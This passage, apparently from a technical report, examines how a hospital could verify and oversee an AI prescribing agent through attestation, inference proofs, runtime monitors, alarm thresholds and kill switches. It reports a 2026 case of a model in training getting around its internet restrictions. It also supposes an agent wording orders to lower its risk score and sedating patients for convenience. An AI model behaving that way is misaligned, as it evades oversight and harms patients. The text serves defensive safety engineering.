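A log entry that names version 3 of the gate doesn't show that version 3 handled the order, even if the hospital's engineers have proved that version 3 enforces R1. An administrator could edit the dose table and start the altered gate without changing the version label. A company that hosts the AI model could swap in a cheaper one at busy times, and the orders would look much the same.

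Engineers can show which system ran in two ways. In attestation, a processor signs a statement of which software it started. Or the model's operator can supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, which others can check without trusting the operator's hardware.

### Attestation

A cloud company can normally read and change the memory of any program on its machines. Protected processors, as Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains, separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version. It encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with a key that the cloud company never holds. A small security processor on the same chip keeps the key and produces the evidence of what is running. For the hospital's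 gate, the steps are:

1. The engineers build the gate from the source code they verified and publish its hash, say 5b2e.
2. Before the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes the first piece of software in it. That piece hashes the next before starting it, and so on up to the gate. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
3. The pharmacy sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
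4. The security processor signs a report containing the first hash and the random number. Its signing key comes from a secret set in the chip's fuses during manufacture. The first piece of software then supplies the other hashes.
5. The pharmacy checks the signature against AMD's certificates, checks the random number, and compares the gate's hash with 5b2e.

If someone had changed the painkiller limit from 15 to 30 mg per kilogram, the hash would differ and the pharmacy would refuse the gate's orders. The report should also cover the key that the gate uses to sign its orders. Otherwise an altered gate could pass on a genuine report from an unaltered copy running elsewhere.

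Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the gate had a backdoor when the engineers built it, the pharmacy would still receive a correct report of its hash. The report also covers only the gate as it started, so an attacker who later takes over the running gate through a bug leaves the hash unchanged. This is another reason to keep the gate small enough to verify.

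### Omega

The hospital's agent also depends on a model, a prompt and tools, which may come from different suppliers. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory an ordinary protected virtual machine doesn't cover. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that attests all of these together. Omega uses AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 GPU with its own protected mode, runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, and checks their tool calls against a policy.

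Omega hashes the platform, the model and the agent once and reuses those hashes. For each request, it adds hashes of the input, the user's policy and the output. The hospital would get evidence tying each order to a particular model and set of instructions.

Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in all. After that, each input and output took about 0.2 seconds, which would come to less than seven minutes a day for the hospital's 2,000 orders.

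In tests with a small language model on web tasks, each step took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs. These figures exclude hashing time. The prototype also ran without the measured start-up or the hardware barriers that are meant to keep agents away from the rest of Omega. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the barriers would add at most 0.03%.

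They also used an automatic prover to show that if a user receives a valid report, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware's own attestation works.

### Trusting the chip maker

That assumption has looked weaker since 2025, when researchers published several attacks that use a device placed between a processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, worked against the latest protected processors from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. These attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such attacks out of scope, as does AMD.

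*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a software attack that extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server chips, without physical access. With that secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any hash, and the pharmacy cannot recognise the forgery.

Attestation therefore replaces trust in the cloud company's staff with trust in the chip maker's design, firmware and handling of keys, which become part of the trusted base. The hospital should name the chip generation and firmware version in its assumptions, and the pharmacy should reject reports from chips whose secrets researchers have extracted.

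It also matters who has the machine. If a cloud company hosts the gate, an attacker needs to get equipment into its data centre. But if the hospital hosts the gate and wants to convince a regulator, the hospital is both the party under suspicion and the owner of the machine, with unlimited private access to it. The regulator should then ask for the gate to run in somebody else's building.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

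Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on the machine that generates them. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. Changing any weight after that would change the fingerprint.

The supplier then runs the model on the hospital's prompt and generates a proof that the committed weights produce the output from that prompt. A list of every multiplication would prove this, but checking it would take as long as running the model, so cryptographers encode the calculation as polynomials, formulas such as x² + 8x + 15.

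Suppose the supplier claims that (x + 3)(x + 5) equals x² + 9x + 15. The true product is x² + 8x + 15, and the two formulas agree only at x = 0. At x = 10, the true product is 195 and the claimed one is 205. If the checker picks x at random from two billion values, the false claim will almost certainly fail. In the same way, a single wrong step among billions changes a polynomial at nearly every point, so a few random points are enough to expose it. The software derives these points from a hash of everything the supplier has already fixed, so the supplier can't choose points where a false claim would pass.

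Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt, the output and the proof can run the check. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true, so a company can prove which model it ran without revealing the weights.

Until recently, these proofs were impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó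 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

FlashProve can't yet prove the hospital's orders, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens and a patient's chart contains thousands. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that accepts up to 16,384. For a 32-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token request, it generates a proof in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The hospital would generate that many in ten days. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

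### The model in the proof and the model in use

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. In an ordinary model, rounding makes the results depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests the chip handles at once.

The whole-number version behaves somewhat differently from the original model. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. The hospital would therefore have to use the whole-number version in practice and repeat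 the safety tests on that version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the ordinary model running and checking random samples of its calculation, with an allowance for rounding. This would catch a supplier that used a cheaper model for a whole reply. But at the default settings, a supplier could get nearly half of the calculation or nearly half of the output tokens wrong in every reply and still pass. Song reports that lowering the share that can go undetected to 10% multiplies the cost of a proof by about 6.6. Even then, the method would be a poor safeguard for medication orders, because changing 300 mg to 600 mg may alter only one token.

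Ticong adds that customers need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the supplier. A supplier that commits to the cheap model from the start can generate valid proofs for every reply.

### The cost per order

Suppose each of the hospital's orders takes 4,096 tokens. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so at the same GPU price, running the model costs about 0.15 cents per order. If Omega's overhead of 7% to 36% applied here, it would add 0.01 to 0.05 cents. Attesting the input and output would take 0.2 seconds of GPU time and add another 0.01 cents.

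| | Attestation | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per order | 0.02 to 0.07 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Extra cost per year | About $180 to $500 | About $47,000 |
| Delay per order | About 0.2 seconds, plus slower running | Nearly 2 minutes, including the check |
| Storage for a year's proofs | – | About 100 TB |

The attestation figures are rough because they combine measurements from different machines and leave out any extra charge for protected hardware. Still, a proof costs about 100 to 250 times as much as attestation. The hospital would also need three GPUs for proofs, and a two-minute wait is too long in an emergency.

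A cheaper option is to attest every order and ask the supplier to prove a random 1%, chosen after the orders have gone out. That takes 20 proofs a day and costs about $470 a year. If the supplier used a different model for 5% of orders, the chance of catching it would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, on the first day and nearly 100% within two weeks. But random checks would probably miss a single altered order.

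The gate enforces R1 and R2 whatever the model proposes, so for these the hospital doesn't need to know which model ran. It can concentrate on proving which gate and dose calculation ran, and both are tiny compared with the model. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, suggests this approach for clinical prescribing. An agent may run an approved dosage program itself, but the system that authorises the order accepts the result only with an attestation or a proof that the registered program produced it.

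The hospital needs to know which model is running because its test results apply only to the model it tested. If the hospital replayed 10,000 past cases through one model and found no overdoses, it can't use that result to judge a model the supplier swapped in later.

### Models that prove their own answers

Even the right model can give a wrong answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit and colleagues propose training a model to prove to a checking program that each answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this checker is fixed and written by people. The checker may question the model over several rounds, in an exchange called an interactive proof. The exchange has to be sound, meaning that the checker almost always rejects a wrong answer, whatever strategy the model uses.

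Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6 and supplies the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6 as proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not supply such an equation, because any sum or difference of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

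*State of the Art Report* (2023) cites a 1992 theorem implying that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes impractically long. In practice, the model has to learn to produce the proofs, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to design the checker and the proof system by hand.

This method works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the hospital's agent might plan the 08:00 drug round and claim that five nurses are the fewest who can do it. The plan shows that five are enough, and a list of five patients who each need a nurse at exactly 08:00 shows that four are too few. The model doesn't need to prove that a dose is within its limit, because the gate can redo the calculation. The method fails for a claim such as "this patient is getting worse",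 because there is no specification to check it against.

### A wrong order with valid evidence

Suppose a confused elderly patient keeps calling out at night, and the agent orders a sedative. The dose is within the limit, and a pharmacist has approved the order. An attestation report shows that the verified gate handled the order, and a cryptographic proof shows that the tested model wrote it. The agent also proves that it calculated the dose correctly.

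The checks establish which programs ran and what they computed. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can satisfy every requirement for an action it requests for the wrong reason, just as a doctor can write a formally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose. An order for a drug whose only purpose is to give the ward a quiet night passes every check, even though it is unethical.

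## Deciding when to stop or call a person

A nurse who knew the patient would probably object to that sedative order, but nobody has time to read 2,000 orders a day closely, so the hospital needs a way to pick out the ones a person should see. Thurzo outlines an escalation scheme that acts when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. To turn this into a working procedure, the engineers have to decide where the estimate comes from, where to set the threshold and what happens if nobody answers.

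In the hospital, a separate AI model reads each order together with the chart and estimates the probability of harm. The engineers might then set these steps:

1. The gate blocks any order that breaks R1 or R2, whatever the estimate.
2. If the estimate is below 1%, the gate sends the order.
3. If the estimate is 1% or more, the gate holds the order until a pharmacist approves or rejects it.
4. If no pharmacist answers within ten minutes, the gate discards the order and offers the ward doctor the hospital's standard treatment for the condition.
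5. If pharmacists reject five orders within an hour, the gate stops accepting orders from the agent, and doctors order by hand.

The design in *SARC* refuses a purchase order when nobody answers. A patient in severe pain can't wait for an answer, so the hospital needs a fallback, preferably one with a proof of safety.

### Simplex

Control engineers have had a design called Simplex since the 1990s. Sha introduces the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program but lets it only rearrange the items, so it can't lose or alter any. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct.

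Deciding when to stop a moving machine is harder, because by the time a check fails it may be too late to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe.

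Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. A monitor checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 30 metres from the wall, the learned controller can keep driving. At 26 metres, the monitor has to brake, because at the next check the car would be 24 metres away and unable to stop in time. The car can therefore always stop before the wall. The proof of this covers the brakes, the monitor and the model of the car, and it holds for any learned controller.

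Sha's medical example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient as a component, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The fallback for the hospital's sedative pump could be to stop it, provided the monitor accounts for the drug the body is still absorbing. Suddenly stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could be fatal, so engineers would need a different fallback and a different proof for that drug.

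Such a proof is often hard to find. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for one by checking each fallback plan as the system runs. At every step, an unverified planner takes the learned controller's next command and adds a plan for then getting to safety. A checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the rest of the plan. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the system follows the plan it stored earlier. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the checker the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

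The guarantee assumes an accurate model and a correct checker. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that in ordinary Simplex, an operating-system crash that stops the monitor or the fallback also ends the guarantee. A monitor that always switched to the fallback would also be safe, but it would be useless because the learned controller would never run. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to safety and the planner and checker never miss one.

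The hospital can use Simplex for the pump but not for most of the agent's orders, because nobody has a patient model that can predict when a standard treatment could still rescue the patient. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that adapting such methods to language models is an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice in industry, borrows the separation between an untrusted model and an independent check but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantee. The hospital therefore has to rely on a person for most risky orders.

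### A hundred reviews a day

Suppose 0.2% of the 2,000 daily orders, or 4, are harmful. The alarm flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each day, on average, staff then review 3.8 harmful orders and 99.8 harmless ones, about 104 in all. The alarm misses one harmful order every five days.

If the engineers change the threshold, they trade reviews against missed orders. The 80% and 99% rows below show invented but typical results for a higher and a lower threshold:

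| Harmful orders flagged | Harmless orders flagged | Reviews per day | Reviews per harmful order found | Harmful orders missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 23 | 7 | 292 |
| 95% | 5% | 104 | 27 | 73 |
| 99% | 20% | 403 | 102 | 15 |

Raising the share of harmful orders found from 80% to 95% requires about 134 extra reviews for each extra harmful order found. Raising it from 95% to 99% requires nearly 1,900. At three minutes per review, staff time is about 1 hour a day at 80%, 5 hours at 95% and 20 hours at 99%.

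Improving the gate makes the alarm look worse, because a smaller share of the orders it flags are harmful. If new rules blocked half of the harmful orders before they reached the alarm, staff would still review about 102 orders a day, but fewer than 2 would be harmful.

If the hospital considers one harmful order as bad as 100 needless reviews, it should review every order with an estimated risk of harm above 1%. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and an AI model's estimates may be far off. If they are accurate, about 1% of the orders with an estimated risk of 1% will be harmful.

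### A threshold from past cases

Conformal risk control sets a threshold without assuming that the estimates are accurate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* past cases whose outcomes are known. A setting λ determines how cautious the alarm is, and a higher λ flags more orders. Each case has a loss between 0 and B, and R(λ) is the average loss at that setting. To keep the expected loss on the next case at or below a target α, the engineers choose the smallest λ for which

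> *n*/(*n* + 1) × R(λ) + B/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the hospital has records of 199 harmful orders. The loss is 1 for an order the alarm misses and 0 for one it flags, so B is 1. If the alarm misses *k* of the 199 orders, the left side is (*k* + 1)/200. For a target of 5%, *k* can be at most 9. The engineers therefore make the alarm more cautious until it misses at most 9. The next harmful order then has at most a 5% chance of getting past the alarm.

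The extra 1 counts the next harmful order as a miss, which is the worst case. Even then, the alarm misses at most 10 of 200 orders. If the next order is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being among those 10 is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 past harmful orders, no threshold meets the 5% target, and the hospital has to flag every order.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. They set the threshold with 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one, so a hospital with an unlucky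 sample could miss more than its target.

The guarantee is also only an average across all patients. If a tenth of harmful orders are for children, the alarm could miss 41% of those and 1% of the harmful orders for adults, and still miss only 5% overall. The hospital would need a separate threshold for children, set from children's cases.

The main assumption is that the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new version of the agent that makes different mistakes would break this assumption, as would an agent that learned to word its orders in ways that lower the risk estimate. The records may also be biased, because the hospital knows only about harmful orders that somebody noticed. If staff and the alarm overlook the same mistakes, the 199 cases will leave out the ones the alarm would miss. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023)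 gives more weight to the past cases most relevant to the new one, but its guarantee weakens as the differences between past and new cases grow.

The guarantee also requires that more caution never increase the loss. This is true if the loss counts only missed orders, but not if the hospital also counts the harm from delaying urgent drugs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits the excess over the target to a term that grows like √(log *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of settings tried and *n* is the number of cases. With 100 settings and 199 cases, this term is about 15 percentage points before any constant factor, which makes a 5% target meaningless.

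### A cautious Bayesian bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that can hold even when future cases don't resemble past ones. Their system keeps several theories of the world and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Suppose the hospital refuses any order with more than a 1% risk of harm, and the agent wants to give a patient a sedative. Three theories are consistent with the chart:

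| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The patient clears the drug normally | 90% | 0.1% |
| The patient clears it slowly | 9% | 2% |
| The patient takes an unrecorded medicine that reacts with it | 1% | 40% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.67%, so a system that used the average would allow the order. But if the patient takes the unrecorded medicine, the risk is 40%. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk among the theories that are plausible enough.

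A theory is plausible enough if its probability is at least a set share, the cut-off, of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With a cut-off of 10%, only normal clearance qualifies, the bound is 0.1%, and the hospital allows the order. With a cut-off of 5%, slow clearance qualifies too, the bound is 2%, and the hospital refuses. With a cut-off below 1%, all three theories qualify, and the bound is 40%.

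To get a guarantee, the hospital has to choose a cut-off that keeps the true theory in the set. The inverse of the true theory's probability never rises in expectation as data come in. This makes it a supermartingale, like V for the sedative pump, so the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. So with 95% probability, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its starting value. If each theory started at 10% or more, the true one stays at or above 0.5%, and any cut-off below that keeps it in the set. With 95% probability, the bound then holds for all later decisions. The drawback is that the hospital refuses the sedative even though the patient probably clears it normally.

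The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. With a million equally likely theories, the cut-off would have to be below 1 in 20 million, and almost any action would look dangerous under some theory in the set. The proof also assumes exact probabilities, while a real system would estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list stopping the agent from finding loopholes in that network as an open problem.

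They tested the bound in a simple game with ten options and up to 25 turns, in which too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games per setting, a very low cut-off prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. A cut-off near 1 rejected few actions and led to frequent explosions. With cut-offs in between, the method did about as well as using the average risk, and sometimes worse on both rewards and explosions, so the evidence that the method is useful is weaker than the theorem.

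Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion. At the hospital, a 1% limit per order would permit as many as 20 harmful orders a day.

### How reviewers respond to alarms

The calculations so far assume that a pharmacist who reviews a harmful order will reject it. But people tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct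 and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, and the readers were not treating patients, so the figures may not apply in practice. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports similar results from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice. The AI's explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers.

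*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a recent trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying from the chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would do with a wrong recommendation.

Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one academic medical centre, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew it and cut alerts by 75%. The hospital's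 scheme is even worse, because 96% of the orders it flags are harmless.

If pharmacists approved 87% of flagged orders regardless of what was in them, 3.3 of the 3.8 harmful ones flagged each day would get through. The alarm misses another 0.2, so 3.5 of the 4 harmful orders a day would reach patients. The hospital would then gain much more from better reviews than from a more sensitive alarm.

Real overrides follow a pattern, and many are correct. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert that appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient hadn't. Some overrides may have been mistakes, but the clinicians were clearly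 responding to the patient's history. A narrow alert probably gets more attention than a general warning of harm.

The hospital could hide the agent's dose until the pharmacist has chosen one, so that the agent's suggestion doesn't bias the choice. It could also add two deliberately faulty orders to each day's reviews, stop them before they reach the pharmacy, and count how many the pharmacists catch. After 50 days, it would have a success rate measured on 100 test cases to use in the alarm calculation.

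An alarm can also mislead people when it doesn't go off. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Nurses may check the roughly 1,900 unflagged orders less carefully because they assume the alarm has already checked them.

### Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the logging rules.

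The article doesn't specify how many orders one person may review or how many errors a reviewer may miss. A hospital that assigned a pharmacist to review 104 flagged orders a day would have an oversight procedure, but it would need test results to show that the procedure worked. A stop button alone also doesn't guarantee a "safe state". If the agent halts halfway through replacing one drug with another, the patient may get both or neither, so engineers have to work out a fallback for each point at which someone might stop it.

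### Halting within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Control Room is one of several layers of protection for OpenAI's most capable models, including isolated environments and monitoring, designed so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room halts research jobs. Every job gets an ID and sends it with each request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, so a fault in a researcher's own code can't disable the check. After a halt order, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. Temporarily stored permissions delay the halt; OpenAI uses them to handle the volume of requests and hopes to eliminate them. If Control Room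 fails, no job gets any output.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, and much more time can pass before that. In September 2026, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case 3 minutes later. The job was expected to stop automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

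A default can resolve that uncertainty, which a faster switch would not have done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI told staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many halts were false alarms, so outsiders can't yet do the alarm calculation for it.

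The hospital's agent sends an order every 43 seconds on average, so a 35-second halt would usually let through one order at most. A two-and-a-half-hour delay would let through about 208. A faulty agent could send ten orders a second, or 350 before the halt took effect, so the gate should also limit the rate. Halting the agent doesn't recall orders that have already reached the pharmacy. Someone there has to hold them, and doctors have to write new ones for the patients still waiting.

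## Keeping guarantees while the system learns

Suppose the hospital halts its agent after a series of bad orders, and the supplier sends a retrained model that no longer makes those mistakes. The engineers must then work out which of their guarantees still apply to the new model.

### What an update destroys

A proof about a neural network covers one set of parameters. For inputs between 0 and 1, the small network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) never exceeds 1, so it stays within its limit of 1.5. If training doubles the first term, the output reaches 2 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If training only multiplies that term by 1.2, the maximum is 1.2 and the network stays within the limit, but the old proof doesn't show this, so the engineers have to run the verifier again.

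The results of the 10,000 replayed cases also expire, and so does the alarm threshold the engineers set from 199 past harmful orders.

The gate still guarantees R1 and R2 after the agent is retrained, because the proof assumes nothing about how the agent picks its orders. However, the agent's available actions and the gate's sources of facts must stay the same. If the new version comes with a tool that sets infusion pumps directly, doses can reach patients without passing the gate. If it can summarise charts and someone connects the gate to the summaries, the gate checks the agent's orders using a patient weight that the agent itself supplied.

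The hospital can also update its agent without changing the weights. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the model's identity stays the same until someone retrains it, while the agent built on it also depends on instructions, tools and credentials that anyone with access can change. An agent that keeps notes on each ward's preferences changes a little every day. The hospital should therefore also record hashes of the instructions, tool list and memory, and treat a change in any of them as an update.

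### Freeze, confine or re-verify

Freezing the whole system, including its memory, preserves every proof. But next year the hospital will admit different patients and stock new drugs, so the assumptions behind the proofs and tests will slowly become false.

The hospital could instead let the agent learn freely behind the gate, much as a shield protects a system during training. The agent can't break R1 or R2 however badly the learning goes, but it can get worse at anything the gate doesn't check. For example, it might learn that sedating restless patients leads to fewer complaints from the ward. Free learning is safer for a task like planning the drug round, where rules can cover most of the possible harm.

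*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) confines the learning further. The base model stays frozen, and the agent may change only a small adapter (a few extra parameters) and the harness. Each change must pass a statistical test. On 52 software-repair tasks, the method raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong base model and from 29 to 34 with another. The choice of base model mattered more than the method, and Sengupta notes that a test of this kind can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

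If the hospital wants larger improvements, it has to re-verify each update before release. For the dose cap, that means running the prover again. Nobody can verify a language model this way, so the engineers have to use statistical methods instead.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a learning algorithm that rarely replaces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with one that performs below a set level. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduces Seldonian algorithms, which extend the idea to any undesirable behaviour that the user can measure.

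The user supplies a measure *g*, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated error rate δ. For data *D*, the algorithm *a* must satisfy

> Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ at 5%, the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy for at most 5% of the data sets it might have received. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the data in two. The 2015 version uses a fifth for the search and the rest for the safety test.
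2. It searches the first part for one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. On the second part, it calculates an upper bound on *g* for that candidate, with 95% confidence.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The split matters because a search finds candidates that pass by luck. If the engineers tested 100 bad candidates on the same test data, and each had a 5% chance of passing, about five would pass.

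The hospital can often run the test without trying the new policy on anybody. Suppose its current policy picks drug A or drug B at random. Of 1,000 patients, 500 got A, of whom 10 had a serious side effect, and 500 got B, of whom 20 did. The new policy would give A to 90% of patients and B to the rest. Each patient on A therefore counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each on B counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The estimated rate of serious side effects under the new policy is (10 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2)/1,000, or 2.2%, compared with 3% now.

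This method, called importance sampling, can't assess an action that the old policy never took. It also works poorly for long sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. A patient whose ten treatment decisions each had a weight of 1.8 would count as about 357 patients, so a few patients could dominate the estimate.

Even for this single decision, 1,000 patients aren't enough. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the observations are independent and lie within a known range, gives an upper bound of about 9.2% for the new policy. If the current 3% is treated as exact, the hospital would need about 76,000 patients to bring the bound below it. With Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve, it would need about 1,400. That assumption is never exactly true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian". In their simulated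 example of predicting job applicants' abilities, the strict algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, and the quasi-Seldonian one needed about 10,000.

Their medical experiment used a simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the constraint was that a new policy must not increase low blood sugar, which can cause coma or death. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

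In another experiment, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference below 0.05, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

These are good demonstrations that the test works when its assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that the future resembles the past. If it doesn't, the guarantees are only approximate, according to the 2015 paper. The method also can't prevent harms that the user never thought to measure.

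*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and safety test to the training of language models. Here *g* concerns the expected harmfulness of the model's answers, which is an average, so a model could pass the test and still give a few very harmful answers if most of its answers are harmless.

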